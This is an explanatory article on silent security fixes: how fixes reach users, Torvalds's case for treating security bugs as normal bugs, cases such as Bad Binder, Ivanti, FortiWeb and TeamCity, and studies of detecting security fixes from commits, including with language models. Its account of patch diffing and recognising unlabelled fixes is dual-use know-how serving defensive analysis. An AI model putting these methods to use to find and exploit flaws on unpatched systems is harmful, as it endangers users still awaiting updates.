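# Silent security fixes when AI can read every commit

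## What is a silent security fix, and how does a fix reach users?

A silent security fix is a code change that repairs a vulnerability but isn't labeled as a security fix when it becomes public. Developers who work this way hope that attackers will overlook the change among ordinary ones until users have installed it. This depends on a shortage of people with the skill to notice the change, see what it repairs and build an attack on systems that still lack it. AI models can now do much of this work. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used to rely on disguising its security fixes. Its guide for developers, *Security Bug Approval Process*, now describes this as a technique that worked "in the past", because AI tools can trace most fixes back to the flaws they repair.

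### The basic terms, with an invented example

Imagine a website that stores photographs in numbered albums. The programmer forgot to check whether an album belongs to the person asking for it, so any signed-in user can type in a different number and see a stranger's pictures.

The missing check is a vulnerability. In the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) the word means, roughly, a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Here confidentiality suffers. One added line, marked with a plus sign, repairs it:

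```
  album = find_album(number)
+ if album.owner != current_user: refuse()
  show(album)
```

The programmer saves this as a commit, one recorded change to the source code, usually with a short message. The message might read "Security: users could open other people's albums" or "Tidy up album lookup". The added line is the same either way, but with the second message the commit is a silent fix.

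A proof of concept is a demonstration that triggers a flaw, such as requesting a friend's album from a test account and getting it. An exploit uses the flaw to gain something the attacker should not have, as a program does when it runs through the album numbers and copies everybody's pictures. The two are similar on the photograph site but can differ greatly in a browser, where a typical proof of concept only crashes the program. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, scored them separately. A proof of concept for Firefox's JavaScript engine counted if it crashed the old version and left the repaired one running. An exploit had to read a secret from a file that JavaScript code should not be able to reach.

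A fix can be accompanied by a CVE, an advisory or both. A CVE is an identifier for a single vulnerability, which lets people be sure they are discussing the same flaw. An advisory tells users that a vulnerability exists, whom it affects and what to do about it. Neither is strictly compulsory. The CVE Program recommends disclosure when a flaw could do significant harm or when outsiders need to act on it, but it requires no particular disclosure policy, so a software maker can fix a flaw quietly without breaking the program's rules.

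A zero-day is a vulnerability for which no fix is available yet. An N-day is one whose fix or description is public but which remains open on systems that have not updated. Google's *Chrome Security Update FAQ* warns that a flaw becomes easier to exploit once a fix is out, because attackers can learn from the fix where to look. Not everyone uses the terms this way. An email to Firefox developers, signed "tom", uses "n-day" only for flaws whose fix has not yet shipped to users. In Help Net Security's *Open-source vulnerability disclosure*, researchers at Aqua Security added a "0.75-day", a flaw that has an official fix but no CVE, so scanning tools cannot find it and security teams do not know they need to update. A silently fixed flaw remains a 0.75-day until someone assigns it a CVE.

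### From private report to installed update

A fix usually starts with a private report. People who find a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, write to the maintainers of the affected part and often copy in a small security team. The kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page makes an exception for bugs found with AI help, which reporters must treat as already public. At Mozilla, the report goes into Bugzilla, the company's bug tracker, where outsiders can see only its ID number. A few trusted people then write the fix. *The Sound of Silence* (2020) pointed out that this secrecy is unusual for open-source projects, which otherwise develop in public.

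In an open-source project, the code for a fix becomes public when a developer merges it into the main branch, and sometimes sooner. For example, anyone can see the contents of Mozilla's shared test servers, so Mozilla's *Fixing Security Bugs* asks developers to test security patches on their own machines. Once the code is public, an outsider can compare the program before and after the change, a technique known as patch diffing.

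Users may have no update to install when a fix first becomes public. According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), a fix in Chrome's main branch typically takes weeks to reach the Stable version that nearly everyone runs, although Google copies security fixes into the current release sooner, depending on their severity. The Linux kernel's rules create a similar delay. Its developers maintain several older versions alongside the newest, and copying a fix to one of them is called backporting. The kernel documentation's *Everything you ever wanted to know about Linux -stable releases* requires that a fix, or an equivalent, already be in the main tree before an older "stable" version can take it. Since the main tree is public, attackers can read the fix before the versions most people use contain it.

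Most people get a kernel, or any other component, from a distribution or device maker "downstream" of its developers, which adds another round of work. *Backporting Security Fixes*, by the Linux distributor Red Hat, gives an example. The developers of the PHP programming language stopped supporting version 5.3 in August 2014. In October a serious flaw turned up in all versions, and the upstream remedy was to move to 5.4, which some customers could not do without breaking their software. Red Hat therefore isolated the fix and applied it to its own 5.3 package. As a result, people can no longer tell from the version number whether a system is safe.

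Willis (2025), writing for Google's vulnerability-hunting team Project Zero, calls the wait between a supplier's fix and its arrival in downstream products the "upstream patch gap". A single product can have many such gaps. Chrome ships with about 1,700 components from other projects, by Google's count, and has to pick up fixes from each of them.

Chrome downloads updates in the background, but the user must complete the last step by restarting the browser, and the flaw remains until then. Willis says more generally that a vulnerability is fixed for the user only once the update is installed. In *The Chromium Chronicle #32*, Ressler (2023) explained the term "patch gap" to Chrome's developers in its narrow sense, the time from the public commit to the release. The wider sense, the time from when a fix becomes public until the update is installed on the user's machine, is the one that matters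 for exposure.

With closed software, outsiders cannot see a fix in the source code before it is released. Microsoft does not publish the Windows source code, and it releases most fixes on the second Tuesday of the month as binaries (the machine-readable form of a program), with a short advisory for each flaw. Attackers can still compare the old and new binaries, but these lack the variable names and structure that make source code readable, and attackers can only start on the day that users can start updating.

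| Stage | Open-source program | Closed program |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | The reporter and a few maintainers know | The reporter and the maker's staff know |
| Fix enters the code | Anyone can read it; most users cannot install it yet | Only the maker, and sometimes its partners, can see it |
| Release | Anyone can read it; direct users can install it | Anyone can compare binaries; users can install it |
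| Backport and package | Anyone can read it; distribution users can now install it | Makers of products that contain the program pass on the binaries |
| Installed update | The user is protected | The user is protected |

Android falls between the two columns because its source code is public but receives security fixes late. Android (2026) told device makers about every flaw in its 6 April 2026 bulletin at least a month before publication, and added links to the source patches on 8 April. According to GrapheneOS, a security-focused variant of Android, device makers can now get patches up to three months early and ship them immediately, as long as they don't publish the details or source code before the agreed date. During those months, some phones have the fix as a binary while its source is still private.

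### Four kinds of secrecy

People often speak of "quiet" fixing as if it were one practice. Software makers in fact hold back four different things, in various combinations.

**A vague commit message** hides the purpose of code that everyone can read. Mozilla tells its developers to leave out words such as "security" and "exploitable", the type of flaw, the affected versions, and the names of the staff who approve security patches, since people who watch the repository know those names. If a patch has to go through the public test servers, Mozilla also suggests mixing it with unrelated work or passing it off as a performance improvement. By contrast, Ressler told Chrome's developers not to obscure code or messages at all, because attackers "are smart and will work around this".

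**A late or missing advisory** leaves a fix without a public security label, either temporarily or permanently. Late labels are routine in the Linux kernel. According to the kernel documentation's *CVEs* page, CVE numbers are assigned automatically only after a fix has reached a stable version, so the code is public first. The kernel's CVE team then numbers any bug fix it identifies, because it considers almost any kernel bug potentially exploitable. SecurityWeek's *Silent Patches Don't Stop Attackers* describes closed-software vendors who issue no CVE or advisory, only a vague line in the list of changes. An attacker can still compare the new binary with the old one to look for the fix.

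**Restricted bug-tracker details** can accompany a fix that is openly labelled as a security fix. Google's *Security Fixes and Rewards* (2026), part of an August release note for Chrome, announced 41 security fixes and listed flaws by CVE number, severity and type, for example a critical "use after free" (a memory error) in the browser's graphics code. Google may keep the full reports closed until most users have updated, and for longer if the flaw is in a shared library that other projects haven't yet fixed. Mozilla usually opens its reports after about six months. Until a report opens, the public knows the flaw exists but can't see the discussion, or often a working test case, which would save an attacker effort.

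**Code withheld until release** is Microsoft's default practice, and Android does it by arrangement. It is the only one of the four that delays when outsiders can start diffing. Mozilla develops in the open but sometimes withholds the test that normally accompanies a fix and triggers the old bug. If the flaw is unusually hard to work out from the patch, the developer can hold the test back until four weeks after the fixed release. Mozilla used to do this for every security fix, but dropped the rule because AI tools had made it seldom worth the trouble.

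Here, a fix is called silent when its message and lack of a security label hide that it concerns security. Chrome's release notes are not silent by this definition, even if Google restricts access to the bug reports.

### The exposure timeline

Four events decide whether a published fix puts a user in danger:

1. The fix becomes public, as source code or as a binary. This is day 0.
2. An attacker recognises it, meaning that the attacker works out that the change repairs a vulnerability and what the vulnerability was.
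3. An exploit works.
4. The user installs the update.

Exposure is the time from the working exploit to the installed update. If recognition takes *R* days, building the exploit another *E* days, and the update arrives *U* days after publication, then

exposure = *U* − (*R* + *E*), or zero if that number is negative.

This measures the opportunity for attack. As Xiao and colleagues note, an attacker with a working exploit still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The measure also leaves out anyone who knew of the flaw before the fix appeared, since the wording of the commit message doesn't affect them. *U* differs from user to user, so one fix can leave some people exposed for weeks and others not at all.

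A vague commit message can lengthen only one of the attacker's two steps, recognition, because the wording no longer matters once the attacker understands the flaw. It can also make *U* worse, because administrators and downstream maintainers who see no sign of a security fix have less reason to hurry.

Suppose, for example, that an attacker needs 20 days to recognise a quiet fix and 30 more to build an exploit, while the user updates on day 40. The exploit is ready on day 50, ten days after the update, so the user is never exposed. If the fix had been plainly labelled as a security fix, the attacker might have recognised it in one day and finished the exploit on day 31, leaving the user exposed for nine days, so in this case the silence protected the user. If recognising the quiet fix and building the exploit take only one day each, the exploit is ready on day 2 and the user is exposed for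 38 days.

| Invented case | Fix recognised | Exploit works | Update installed | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet fix, slow attacker | Day 20 | Day 50 | Day 40 | None |
| Labelled fix, slow exploit-building | Day 1 | Day 31 | Day 40 | 9 days |
| Quiet fix, fast attacker | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 40 | 38 days |
| Quiet fix, slow recognition, fast exploit-building | Day 20 | Day 21 | Day 40 | 19 days |
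| Labelled fix, fast attacker, prompt update | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 10 | 8 days |

The last two rows show how silence can lengthen a user's exposure. A user who would have updated on day 10 after a clear warning, but waits until day 40 after a vague message, is exposed for 19 days instead of 8, even if the vague message still delays recognition by 20 days. Once exploits arrive before updates do, exposure shrinks by a day for each day the message delays recognition and grows by a day for each day it delays the update.

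## Why have software makers fixed security bugs quietly?

Sometimes the reason was neglect. *The Hidden Harm of Silent Patches* (2022), by the security company Rapid7, describes the "bad old days" when researchers reported a bug to a big vendor, heard nothing, and later found that their proof of concept no longer worked. Nobody credited them, explained the change or assigned a CVE.

Other developers have kept quiet on principle. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and leads its development, gave the fullest defence of this in July 2008, during an angry exchange on the kernel's public mailing list.

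### Torvalds's case against special treatment

The exchange concerned Linux 2.6.25.10, a stable release. A critic writing from the address "pageexec" asked when the developers would explain why they were "covering up security impact of bugs". Torvalds (2008) replied that he considered security bugs just "normal bugs". He wrote that he didn't cover them up, but saw no reason to track them or announce them as special. When the critic complained that announcements of stable releases never contained the word "security", Torvalds repeated that "they are just normal bugs".

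He had several arguments for this, and the best known is about attackers. Commit messages are as public as the code, so he thought a note about a security hole would invite "script kiddies", unskilled attackers who rely on other people's tools, to try it. He was thinking of universities, where many clever young people would want to see whether an attack worked. He therefore objected to any keyword, such as "security" or "exploitable", that people could use to search the project's history for holes. A message still had to explain the fix, and he accepted the word "overflow" if an honest explanation contained it, so he didn't go as far as Mozilla, with its advice on disguising a patch. He wanted the working demonstration kept private, and people were to send it to the security list right after posting the patch in public.

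An early announcement would also have reached users before they could install the fix. Torvalds estimated that distributions usually needed at least another week or two to ship a fix he had just merged. If he made a big deal of every possible security bug in the meantime, he wrote, "I'd be helping the people you want to protect against!"

Torvalds also wanted fixes released quickly. Under an embargo, a finished fix waits while distributions prepare their packages, and he wouldn't take part in one. He avoided announcing security bugs partly because he thought announcements almost inevitably led to embargoes. Al Viro, another kernel developer, had just tried an embargo and regretted it. In April 2008 Viro found a flaw that let any user send any signal to any process, including signals that shut down other people's programs, and he reported it to vendor-sec, a private mailing list for distributions.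 His trivial patch changed a single function, yet the embargo lasted a month. Viro also said that such a list was a prime target for infiltration by people who trade in zero-days.

Torvalds also argued that nobody can reliably tell which bugs are security bugs, because developers often don't realise that a bug could have been a security issue. People who install only the marked fixes will miss all the others, so he thought the marking misled them and called it "mostly security theater". Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernels, therefore advises users to take every stable update rather than pick out the ones that matter for security.

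Sorting bugs takes work, too. Theodore Ts'o, a kernel developer who had led work on network security standards, told the critics in the same thread that they could pay a distribution to do it. He thought much of the effort would be wasted if the kernel developers did it. For example, a distribution might take one copy of the kernel in autumn 2006 and the next in autumn 2008, so a bug introduced and fixed between those dates would never reach its customers.

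Torvalds can consistently hold that a security label means little and that it helps attackers, because attackers and defenders need different things from it. An attacker needs only one exploitable bug, so even an incomplete list is useful, but a defender has to close all of them and can't tell from such a list when the job is done.

The argument about script kiddies fails if attackers can understand unmarked fixes. The other two arguments don't depend on what attackers can understand, because an embargo would still take time and labels would still miss bugs even if every attacker understood every commit.

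### The charge of a cover-up

Brad Spengler develops grsecurity, a set of patches that harden the Linux kernel. In *Linux's unofficial security-through-coverup policy* (2008), a post to a mailing list for security researchers, he accused the kernel developers of intentionally covering up security fixes. He pointed out that they had promised the opposite in their own documentation: "We prefer to fully disclose the bug as soon as possible."

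His example came from the same 2.6.25.10 release. The announcement listed only "assorted bugfixes", and the commit message for one of them referred to a "task_struct leak", which means little to anyone but a kernel programmer. Spengler said it took only "about an hour or so" to write a proof of concept for this flaw, which had been in 64-bit kernels since January (quoted in a reply by Kletnieks, 2008). So even in 2008, the vague wording gave little protection once a skilled person had found the right commit. But the hour doesn't include picking out that commit from all the others, which is the step a vague message is meant to slow down.

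Valdis Kletnieks asked Spengler what should happen when a developer fixes a bug without realising that it is exploitable. The critics regarded that as a separate matter. One of them wrote in a comment on the Linux news site LWN that the complaint was about impact that developers already knew and left out. When pageexec suggested to Torvalds that he consciously did not report the security impact of bugs even when he knew better, Torvalds answered "Yes" and gave script kiddies as his reason. The two sides largely agreed about what he was doing but disagreed about whether he should do it.

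The critics thought that the secrecy hid fixes from users but not from attackers. Attackers would spot a fix however obscure its message, according to another comment on LWN. Spengler added that source code doesn't help users who aren't both programmers and security experts, while the experts can compare Microsoft's binaries without any source. In a message quoted by Grubb (2008), of Red Hat, the security researcher Dave Aitel said that the critics held Linux to a higher standard than a company, and that they saw it as essentially lying when maintainers knowingly left a patch's serious security consequences out of the comments. Robert Peaslee replied that nobody was hiding security bugs, only declining to give them special treatment. The organisers of the Pwnie Awards, which security researchers hand out for the year's best and worst work, nominated Torvalds for the 2008 award for Lamest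 Vendor Response.

Viro contributed the most useful evidence by tracing a single mistake through several operating systems. It arose when one part of a program closed a file while another part was still placing a lock on it. FreeBSD's developers fixed this in 2003. OpenBSD's developers, who had written the code FreeBSD started from, didn't pick up the fix, and Viro found the hole still open there in July 2008. A Linux developer fixed the Linux version in 2005, treating it as odd behaviour. Viro was certain nobody had noticed it was a security problem, and the fix didn't reach the older 2.4 series at the time. The flaw he took to vendor-sec was the same mistake in another part of Linux.

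This supports Torvalds, because developers had missed what they were fixing, but it also supports his critics, because a fix that nobody recognised as a security fix failed to spread to other systems that needed it. Even a security label didn't always help, since OpenBSD's developers also missed the 2008 flaw, which had CVEs. Viro wanted developers to think about security implications and mention them in the changelog, though he warned that nobody could rely on it.

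Kroah-Hartman proposed resolving the conflict with the documentation by replacing its promise of full disclosure with a promise of a prompt fix and update. The practice continued. In 2024, the kernel project began issuing its own CVEs and assigning them to a broad range of bug fixes. This approach is closer to Torvalds's view of bugs than to the selective marking his critics had asked for.

### Bad Binder: a fix that missed the phones

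Advice to take every update doesn't help people whose supplier ignores it. Android phones run kernels adapted from Linux, and in the late 2010s fixes missing from Android's monthly security bulletin often never reached phones already on sale. Maddie Stone (2019), of Google's Project Zero, described the consequences for one bug, CVE-2019-2215, known as "Bad Binder".

In November 2017, an automated testing system called syzbot found a memory error in Binder, the part of Android that lets programs communicate with each other. It sent a report to public mailing lists, including code that triggered the bug. Developers fixed the bug in February 2018, in Linux 4.14 and three Android kernel versions. Neither the report nor the Linux patch mentioned security implications. The bug never received a CVE identifier or appeared in a bulletin, so many released phones, including Google's Pixel and Pixel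 2, stayed vulnerable.

In late summer 2019 Google received information suggesting that NSO Group, the company behind the Pegasus spyware, had an Android exploit. The details, which came from marketing material, included the phones on which the exploit worked and the fact that Linux had patched the flaw "without a CVE". To identify the flaw, Stone compared the Binder code of the Pixel 2, which was on the list, with that of the Pixel 3, which wasn't, and found one change that fitted every clue. The fix was silent only because no one had said what the bug could do; its commit message openly described a "use-after-free" error.

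Project Zero told Android about the flaw's security implications on 26 September 2019. Android notified its partners and gave them updates within 24 hours. Project Zero published the flaw on 3 October, Android added it to the October bulletin on 6 October, and updates for the affected Pixels were available from 7 October. The fix had existed for about 20 months without reaching those phones, and it became available to them 11 days after Android learned of the security implications. Some of the hurry came from the belief that attackers were already using the flaw. Still, Android had no reason to put the fix in a security bulletin until somebody recognised it as a security fix.

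The missing label clearly delayed defenders, but whether it also delayed attackers is unknown. The record doesn't show when the exploit's makers discovered the flaw or whether the fix led them to it. The marketing material shows only that the sellers knew about the fix by 2019. Stone had no sample of the exploit and inferred from this material that attackers were using it. Direct evidence came in January 2020, when the security company Trend Micro reported in *First Binder Exploit Linked to SideWinder APT Group* (2020) that an app called Camero in the Google Play Store had used the flaw to compromise phones and collect their users' data. By then, Project Zero's proof of concept was also public, so the app doesn't establish how much attackers learned from the original fix.

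Stone recommended that Android make all devices sync regularly with both upstream Linux and Android's common kernel. Syncing with upstream alone might not have been enough in this case, because the upstream patch went only into Linux 4.14 and many phones ran older versions.

### Ivanti: a bug that looked minor

Ivanti's silence, too, seems to have started with a misjudgement. Ivanti Connect Secure is an appliance that gives employees remote access to their company's network. Ivanti fully fixed CVE-2025-22457 in version 22.7R2.6, released on 11 February 2025. According to CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerability in Ivanti Products* (2025), the flaw was at first taken for an ordinary product bug. Mandiant, Google's threat intelligence team, explained why in a post reproduced by the vulnerability database GCVE. An attacker could overflow the program's memory only with a limited set of characters, which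 seemed to rule out anything worse than a crash.

Mandiant thought it "likely" that UNC5221, a group it suspects of spying for China, had studied Ivanti's February patch and found a complicated way to run its own code on appliances that lacked the patch. Mandiant saw the earliest evidence of attacks in mid-March, SecurityWeek reported. Ivanti disclosed the vulnerability only on 3 April, according to CyberScoop, 51 days after shipping the fix.

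If Mandiant is right, the lack of a security label didn't stop the attackers, who needed about a month at most, though it may have slowed them. Rapid7, in *Ivanti Connect Secure CVE-2025-22457 exploited in the wild* (2025), reported a full demonstration of the attack by 10 April, a week after disclosure, and called the flaw "not trivial to exploit". But Rapid7 knew that a working attack existed, while anyone studying the patch in February would have had to look for one without knowing whether it was possible. The record doesn't show how UNC5221's time was split between noticing the change and building the exploit. Mandiant's account is also an inference. If the group found the flaw some other way, it made no difference to them how the fix was labelled.

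Defenders lost 51 days of warning, and attacks were under way for nearly three weeks of that time. The loss was smaller than it sounds because customers who installed Ivanti's critical updates for Connect Secure were protected without knowing about this flaw. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security noted in *Ivanti security advisory (AV25-074)* (2025) that Ivanti had published those updates on the day of the quiet fix. In *Ivanti Releases Security Updates for Connect Secure, Policy Secure & ZTA Gateways* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA later called for further action on Connect Secure appliances that had not received the latest version by 28 February. Some victims were running Pulse Connect Secure 9.1x, an older product that Ivanti had stopped supporting at the end of 2024. An earlier warning couldn't have given them a patch, but it would have given them a stronger reason to replace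 the appliance. Ivanti said that a "limited number" of customers had been exploited, and nobody has shown how many of them would have updated sooner if they had known about the flaw.

### FortiWeb: attackers had the exploit first

FortiWeb is Fortinet's firewall for web applications. On 6 October 2025 the security company Defused published an exploit that it had caught with a honeypot, a decoy system meant to attract attackers. The exploit gave administrator access to someone without an account. The Stack, in *Fortinet firewalls under widespread attack no CVE yet for bug*, cited researchers who had evidence that attackers had created accounts as early as July.

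Fortinet released FortiWeb 8.0.2 on 28 October (Hackread, *Fortinet Issues Fixes as FortiWeb Takeover Flaw Sees Active Attacks*). Rapid7 tested the public exploit and found that it worked on 8.0.1 but failed on 8.0.2 (*Critical vulnerability in Fortinet FortiWeb exploited in the wild*). Yet VulnCheck pointed out that the release notes didn't mention a related fix (*Fortinet FortiWeb Exploitation Hits Silently Patched Vulnerability*). Fortinet assigned CVE-2025-64446 and published its advisory, *Path confusion vulnerability in GUI*, on 14 November.

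It isn't clear whether Fortinet fixed the flaw silently on purpose. Rapid7 said other changes in 8.0.2 might have broken the exploit by coincidence. According to SecurityWeek, the security company watchTowr thought Fortinet had probably learned of the October attacks and patched the flaw without saying so. Fortinet had given no explanation by the time VulnCheck wrote about the case.

Whatever the motive, silence couldn't keep this flaw from attackers, because a working exploit had been public for 22 days when the fix came out. Defenders then went 17 days with the fix available and no official reason to hurry. If the silence delayed mass attacks, the benefit was probably small. Rapid7 described the exploitation since October as targeted and expected it to broaden after the advisory, but watchTowr was already calling the attacks "widespread and ongoing" before the flaw had a CVE. Nobody has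 published a count of customers who postponed 8.0.2 and were then attacked. The number at risk is also uncertain. VulnCheck reported two searches for FortiWeb devices exposed to the internet, one of which found fewer than 300 and the other almost 2,700.

### JetBrains and Rapid7: what counts as a silent patch?

JetBrains makes TeamCity, a server that companies use to build and test software. In February 2024, Rapid7 reported two flaws in it. The more serious one let an attacker without an account take over the server.

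JetBrains and Rapid7 disagreed about how to announce the fix. JetBrains said in *Insights and Timeline* (2024) that it had proposed to release the fix and email customers about the flaws at the same time, publish the CVE records and a blog post a few days later, and hold back technical details until a significant number of customers had upgraded. Rapid7 called this silent patching and refused. It wanted full details published with the fix. Its policy, quoted in *CVE-2024-27198 and CVE-2024-27199* (2024), was that if a vendor made an update generally available without coordination, Rapid7 would aim to publish the details within 24 hours. JetBrains decided to release the fix without coordinating with Rapid7.

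It released the fix at 3:00 pm Central European Time on 4 March and began emailing customers a warning five minutes later. The first blog post, at 3:06 pm, gave no details of the security issues. A second post described both flaws at 3:59 pm. Rapid7, which had noticed the release on its own, published full details at 8:23 pm, including how to carry out the attack.

The first exploitation attempts came the same day, according to SecurityWeek. JetBrains said in *Preventing Exploits* (2024) that customers began reporting compromised servers after Rapid7's publication. Some found their files encrypted for ransom. One customer woke up to the warnings on 5 March and found that intruders had already created accounts on the server.

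JetBrains denied that it had ever planned a silent fix, and the public went without a description of the flaws for only about an hour, which can't have delayed defenders much. JetBrains mainly wanted to withhold instructions for exploiting them, and Rapid7's post saved attackers the work of analysing the patch and building an exploit.

The episode is therefore decent evidence against publishing an exploit on the day of the fix, though that evidence rests largely on one side's account. It doesn't support hiding that a fix concerns security. JetBrains had emailed customers that afternoon to tell them to hurry, and it knew of many who had patched before Rapid7's post appeared.

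Tod Beardsley, then Rapid7's director of research, conceded in *The resounding negative effects of silent patches* that fully documented patches may help casual attackers, but argued that a company's users and defenders far outnumber them. That is true, but it only weakly supports full documentation, because one casual attacker with a working exploit can try it on every exposed server.

JetBrains also thought its approach would work because it had obfuscated the patch, deliberately making the changed code hard to analyse. It argued that reverse-engineering a patch takes time and "high technical skill". It said, without giving figures, that attackers had exploited its other vulnerabilities more slowly and less often when no exploit was public. Beardsley, in a later article, thought that AI had changed this: "given enough prompt engineering, all patches are advisories." The TeamCity case can't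 show who is right, because Rapid7 already knew the flaws when it examined the release and published them less than five and a half hours after the fix came out, too soon to learn how long the obfuscation would have hidden them.

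## Can an outsider tell which commits are security fixes?

Unlike Rapid7, an outsider watching a public repository usually doesn't know which flaws to look for, and must first pick out the security fixes from among new features, ordinary bug fixes and code cleanup.

Mozilla eventually publishes which Firefox commits fixed which vulnerabilities, which gave researchers an early chance to measure how hard security fixes are to spot. In the year or so between Firefox 3 and Firefox 3.5, developers added 14,416 ordinary commits to the main repository and 125 that fixed vulnerabilities, about one fix in every 116 commits. *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (Barth, Li and colleagues, 2011) calculates how many commits an attacker would have had to inspect to find a fix before users received it.

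### Finding Firefox fixes without reading the code

One way to spot Firefox security fixes took almost no effort. Commit messages usually included a bug report number, which anyone could look up in Bugzilla, Mozilla's bug tracker. If the report was restricted, the commit almost certainly fixed a vulnerability. In a simulation covering 300 days of Firefox 3 development, this method exposed an unreleased fix on 260 days. People connected with Metasploit, a collection of attack tools, were already using the method, and Mozilla responded by obscuring its commit messages.

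Barth and colleagues then asked what an attacker could do if Mozilla obscured the messages perfectly. They trained a standard statistical classifier on each commit's author, the part of the program and type of file that changed, the size of the change, and the day and time, leaving out the message and the code itself. Each time Mozilla announced the vulnerabilities fixed in an update, the researchers used the announcement to label older commits and retrained the classifier. It then ranked the newer commits by how likely they were to be security fixes, and the imagined attacker inspected them from the top.

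The researchers counted the days between the attacker's first find and Mozilla's next security update as extra exposure. Over 229 days, inspecting one commit a day added 89 days of exposure, and inspecting two added 148. When they counted only flaws rated high or critical, inspecting two commits a day still added 131 days.

Ranking helped, but an attacker could manage without it. An attacker who inspected commits in random order gained 47 days by reading one a day and 82 days by reading two. At seven or more a day, random and ranked inspection did about equally well. Firefox received about 39 commits a day, few enough for one patient person to sample. The results for Firefox 3.5 were similar, although random inspection did worse there.

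The calculation assumes an attacker who recognises every fix on inspection and has a working exploit at once, so *E* is zero in the exposure formula. An attacker who overlooked one fix each day would have had to inspect 12 commits a day instead of two to gain about the same exposure.

### What gives a repair away

The commit author's name was the classifier's strongest clue. Of the 516 people who contributed to Firefox 3, only 38 wrote a security fix, and the four with the highest share of fixes all belonged to Mozilla's security group. But when the researchers hid the author from the classifier, the attacker lost only about eight days of exposure on average, because each clue was weak alone and the others made up for the missing one.

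The code offers further clues that this classifier ignored, and a vague commit message doesn't hide them. A short commit that adds a limit on input size or a check on who is making a request looks like many earlier security fixes, and an attached test can also reveal the fix.

For language models, however, the message has been by far the most useful clue. Loose, Bienhüls and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection*, trained 270 models on data from 20 collections totaling more than 180,000 commits. They scored the models with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged commits that really are fixes) and recall (the share of fixes that the model flags). CodeBERT, a small model, scored 0.88 with the whole commit, 0.86 with only the message, and 0.64 with only the code. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the value of messages,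 because the builders of some collections found their fixes by searching messages for keywords.

Leaving keywords out of commit messages, as Torvalds wanted, defeats a simple search but evidently leaves other clues that a model can learn from. In *VFCionX*, Cui, Wu and colleagues searched commit messages from Linux and four other projects for 89 telltale terms and found only 16% of the known fixes. A language model they trained on the same kind of messages reached an F1 of 75%, and 80% when it could also read the linked discussions. A model trained on the code changes alone reached 62%.

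Developers often describe the flaw openly anyway. In *What Do They Fix?*, Li, Pu and colleagues (2026) found direct or indirect signs of the type of flaw in 91% of the commit titles or messages for 227 security bugs that an earlier tool had identified. Their system classified Linux vulnerabilities by type with 90% accuracy when it found such hints and 78% when it didn't. Leaving out the hints would therefore make fixes harder to recognize, but far from impossible.

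Binaries come with no commit message. Li (2025), in *Empirical Study of Code Large Language Models for Binary Security Patch Detection*, tested 19 code models on 19,448 samples. Models without special training struggled, even with elaborate prompting. Training helped, especially when the models received the binary as pseudo-code, a rough reconstruction of readable source code, instead of machine instructions.

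### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector produces many false alarms if security fixes are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 commits are security fixes, and that a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 18 of the 20 fixes and 49 of the 980 ordinary commits, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms are false even though it classifies almost 95% of the commits correctly.

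The general formula is

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)),

where *b* is the share of commits that are fixes (the base rate), *r* is recall and *f* is the share of ordinary commits wrongly flagged. Here precision is 27%. With the same detector and Firefox 3's base rate of 0.86%, it would be 13.5%.

Researchers usually test detectors on collections with a far higher share of fixes than a real repository has, which makes precision look better. Fixes made up about 10% of the commits that Cui and colleagues used. Their full system, which read both messages and code, had a precision of 77% and a recall of 87%. GPT-4.5, given a few examples, had a precision of 58% and a recall of 95%.

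*From LLMs to Agents* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on PatchDB, a large collection of C and C++ commits. The reported rates imply that more than half of the test commits were security fixes. GPT-5 was given the code change without the commit message. Of the commits it flagged, 73% were fixes, but it also flagged 18% of the ordinary commits. The researchers limited its answers to 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, which may have left it little room to reason. Another method in the paper gave the models the CVE number, so its results don't show how well they can detect silent fixes.

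The table applies the rates from these studies to the invented stream of 1,000 commits. Some of the rates are calculated from other figures in the studies. The last row uses Loose and colleagues' strict limit on false alarms.

| Detector | Share of fixes caught | Share of ordinary commits wrongly flagged | True alarms (of 20) | False alarms (of 980) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 5% | 18 | 49 |
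| Trained system, messages and code | 87% | 3% | 17 | 29 |
| GPT-4.5 with a few examples | 95% | 7.7% | 19 | 75 |
| GPT-5, code only | 40% | 17.6% | 8 | 172 |
| Trained models, code only, unfamiliar projects | At most 20% | 0.5% | At most 4 | 5 |

The trained system's precision falls from 77% to 37% in this stream, although the detector hasn't changed. The rows don't allow a fair comparison between models, because the researchers used different commits and gave the models different information.

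Base rates also depend on what counts as a security fix. *Security Fix Dynamics* (2026) counted 18,726 Linux commits written since 2021 that fix a published CVE, or roughly nine a day. Firefox 3 had one every three days. Linux has so many partly because its CVE team uses broad criteria, so an attacker there can find a security fix more easily than one that reveals a bug worth exploiting. About 39% of the Linux fixes belong to a series of related commits, so a detector that reads commits one at a time gets only part of the repair.

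### New projects, unreported fixes and remembered answers

A detector that does well on familiar projects may have learned those projects' habits instead of what a security fix looks like. Cui and colleagues trained and tested their system on the same five projects and didn't reserve the latest commits for testing. Loose and colleagues measured the effect of familiarity by keeping whole projects out of training, and the F1 scores of their code-only models fell by 16% to 28%. With false alarms limited to 0.5% of ordinary commits, every code-only model they had trained missed at least 80% of the fixes. Results on later commits were even worse, but the researchers attributed this mostly to a changing mix of projects in the data.

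In a sample of security fixes that the largest model missed in the better-labelled data, the code change alone lacked the decisive evidence in 54% of cases. Identifying those fixes required knowing how the rest of the program used the code and what an attacker could control. Giving the models more of the surrounding code didn't reliably help. A model has to find and use the relevant parts of the program, which is closer to how a human expert works.

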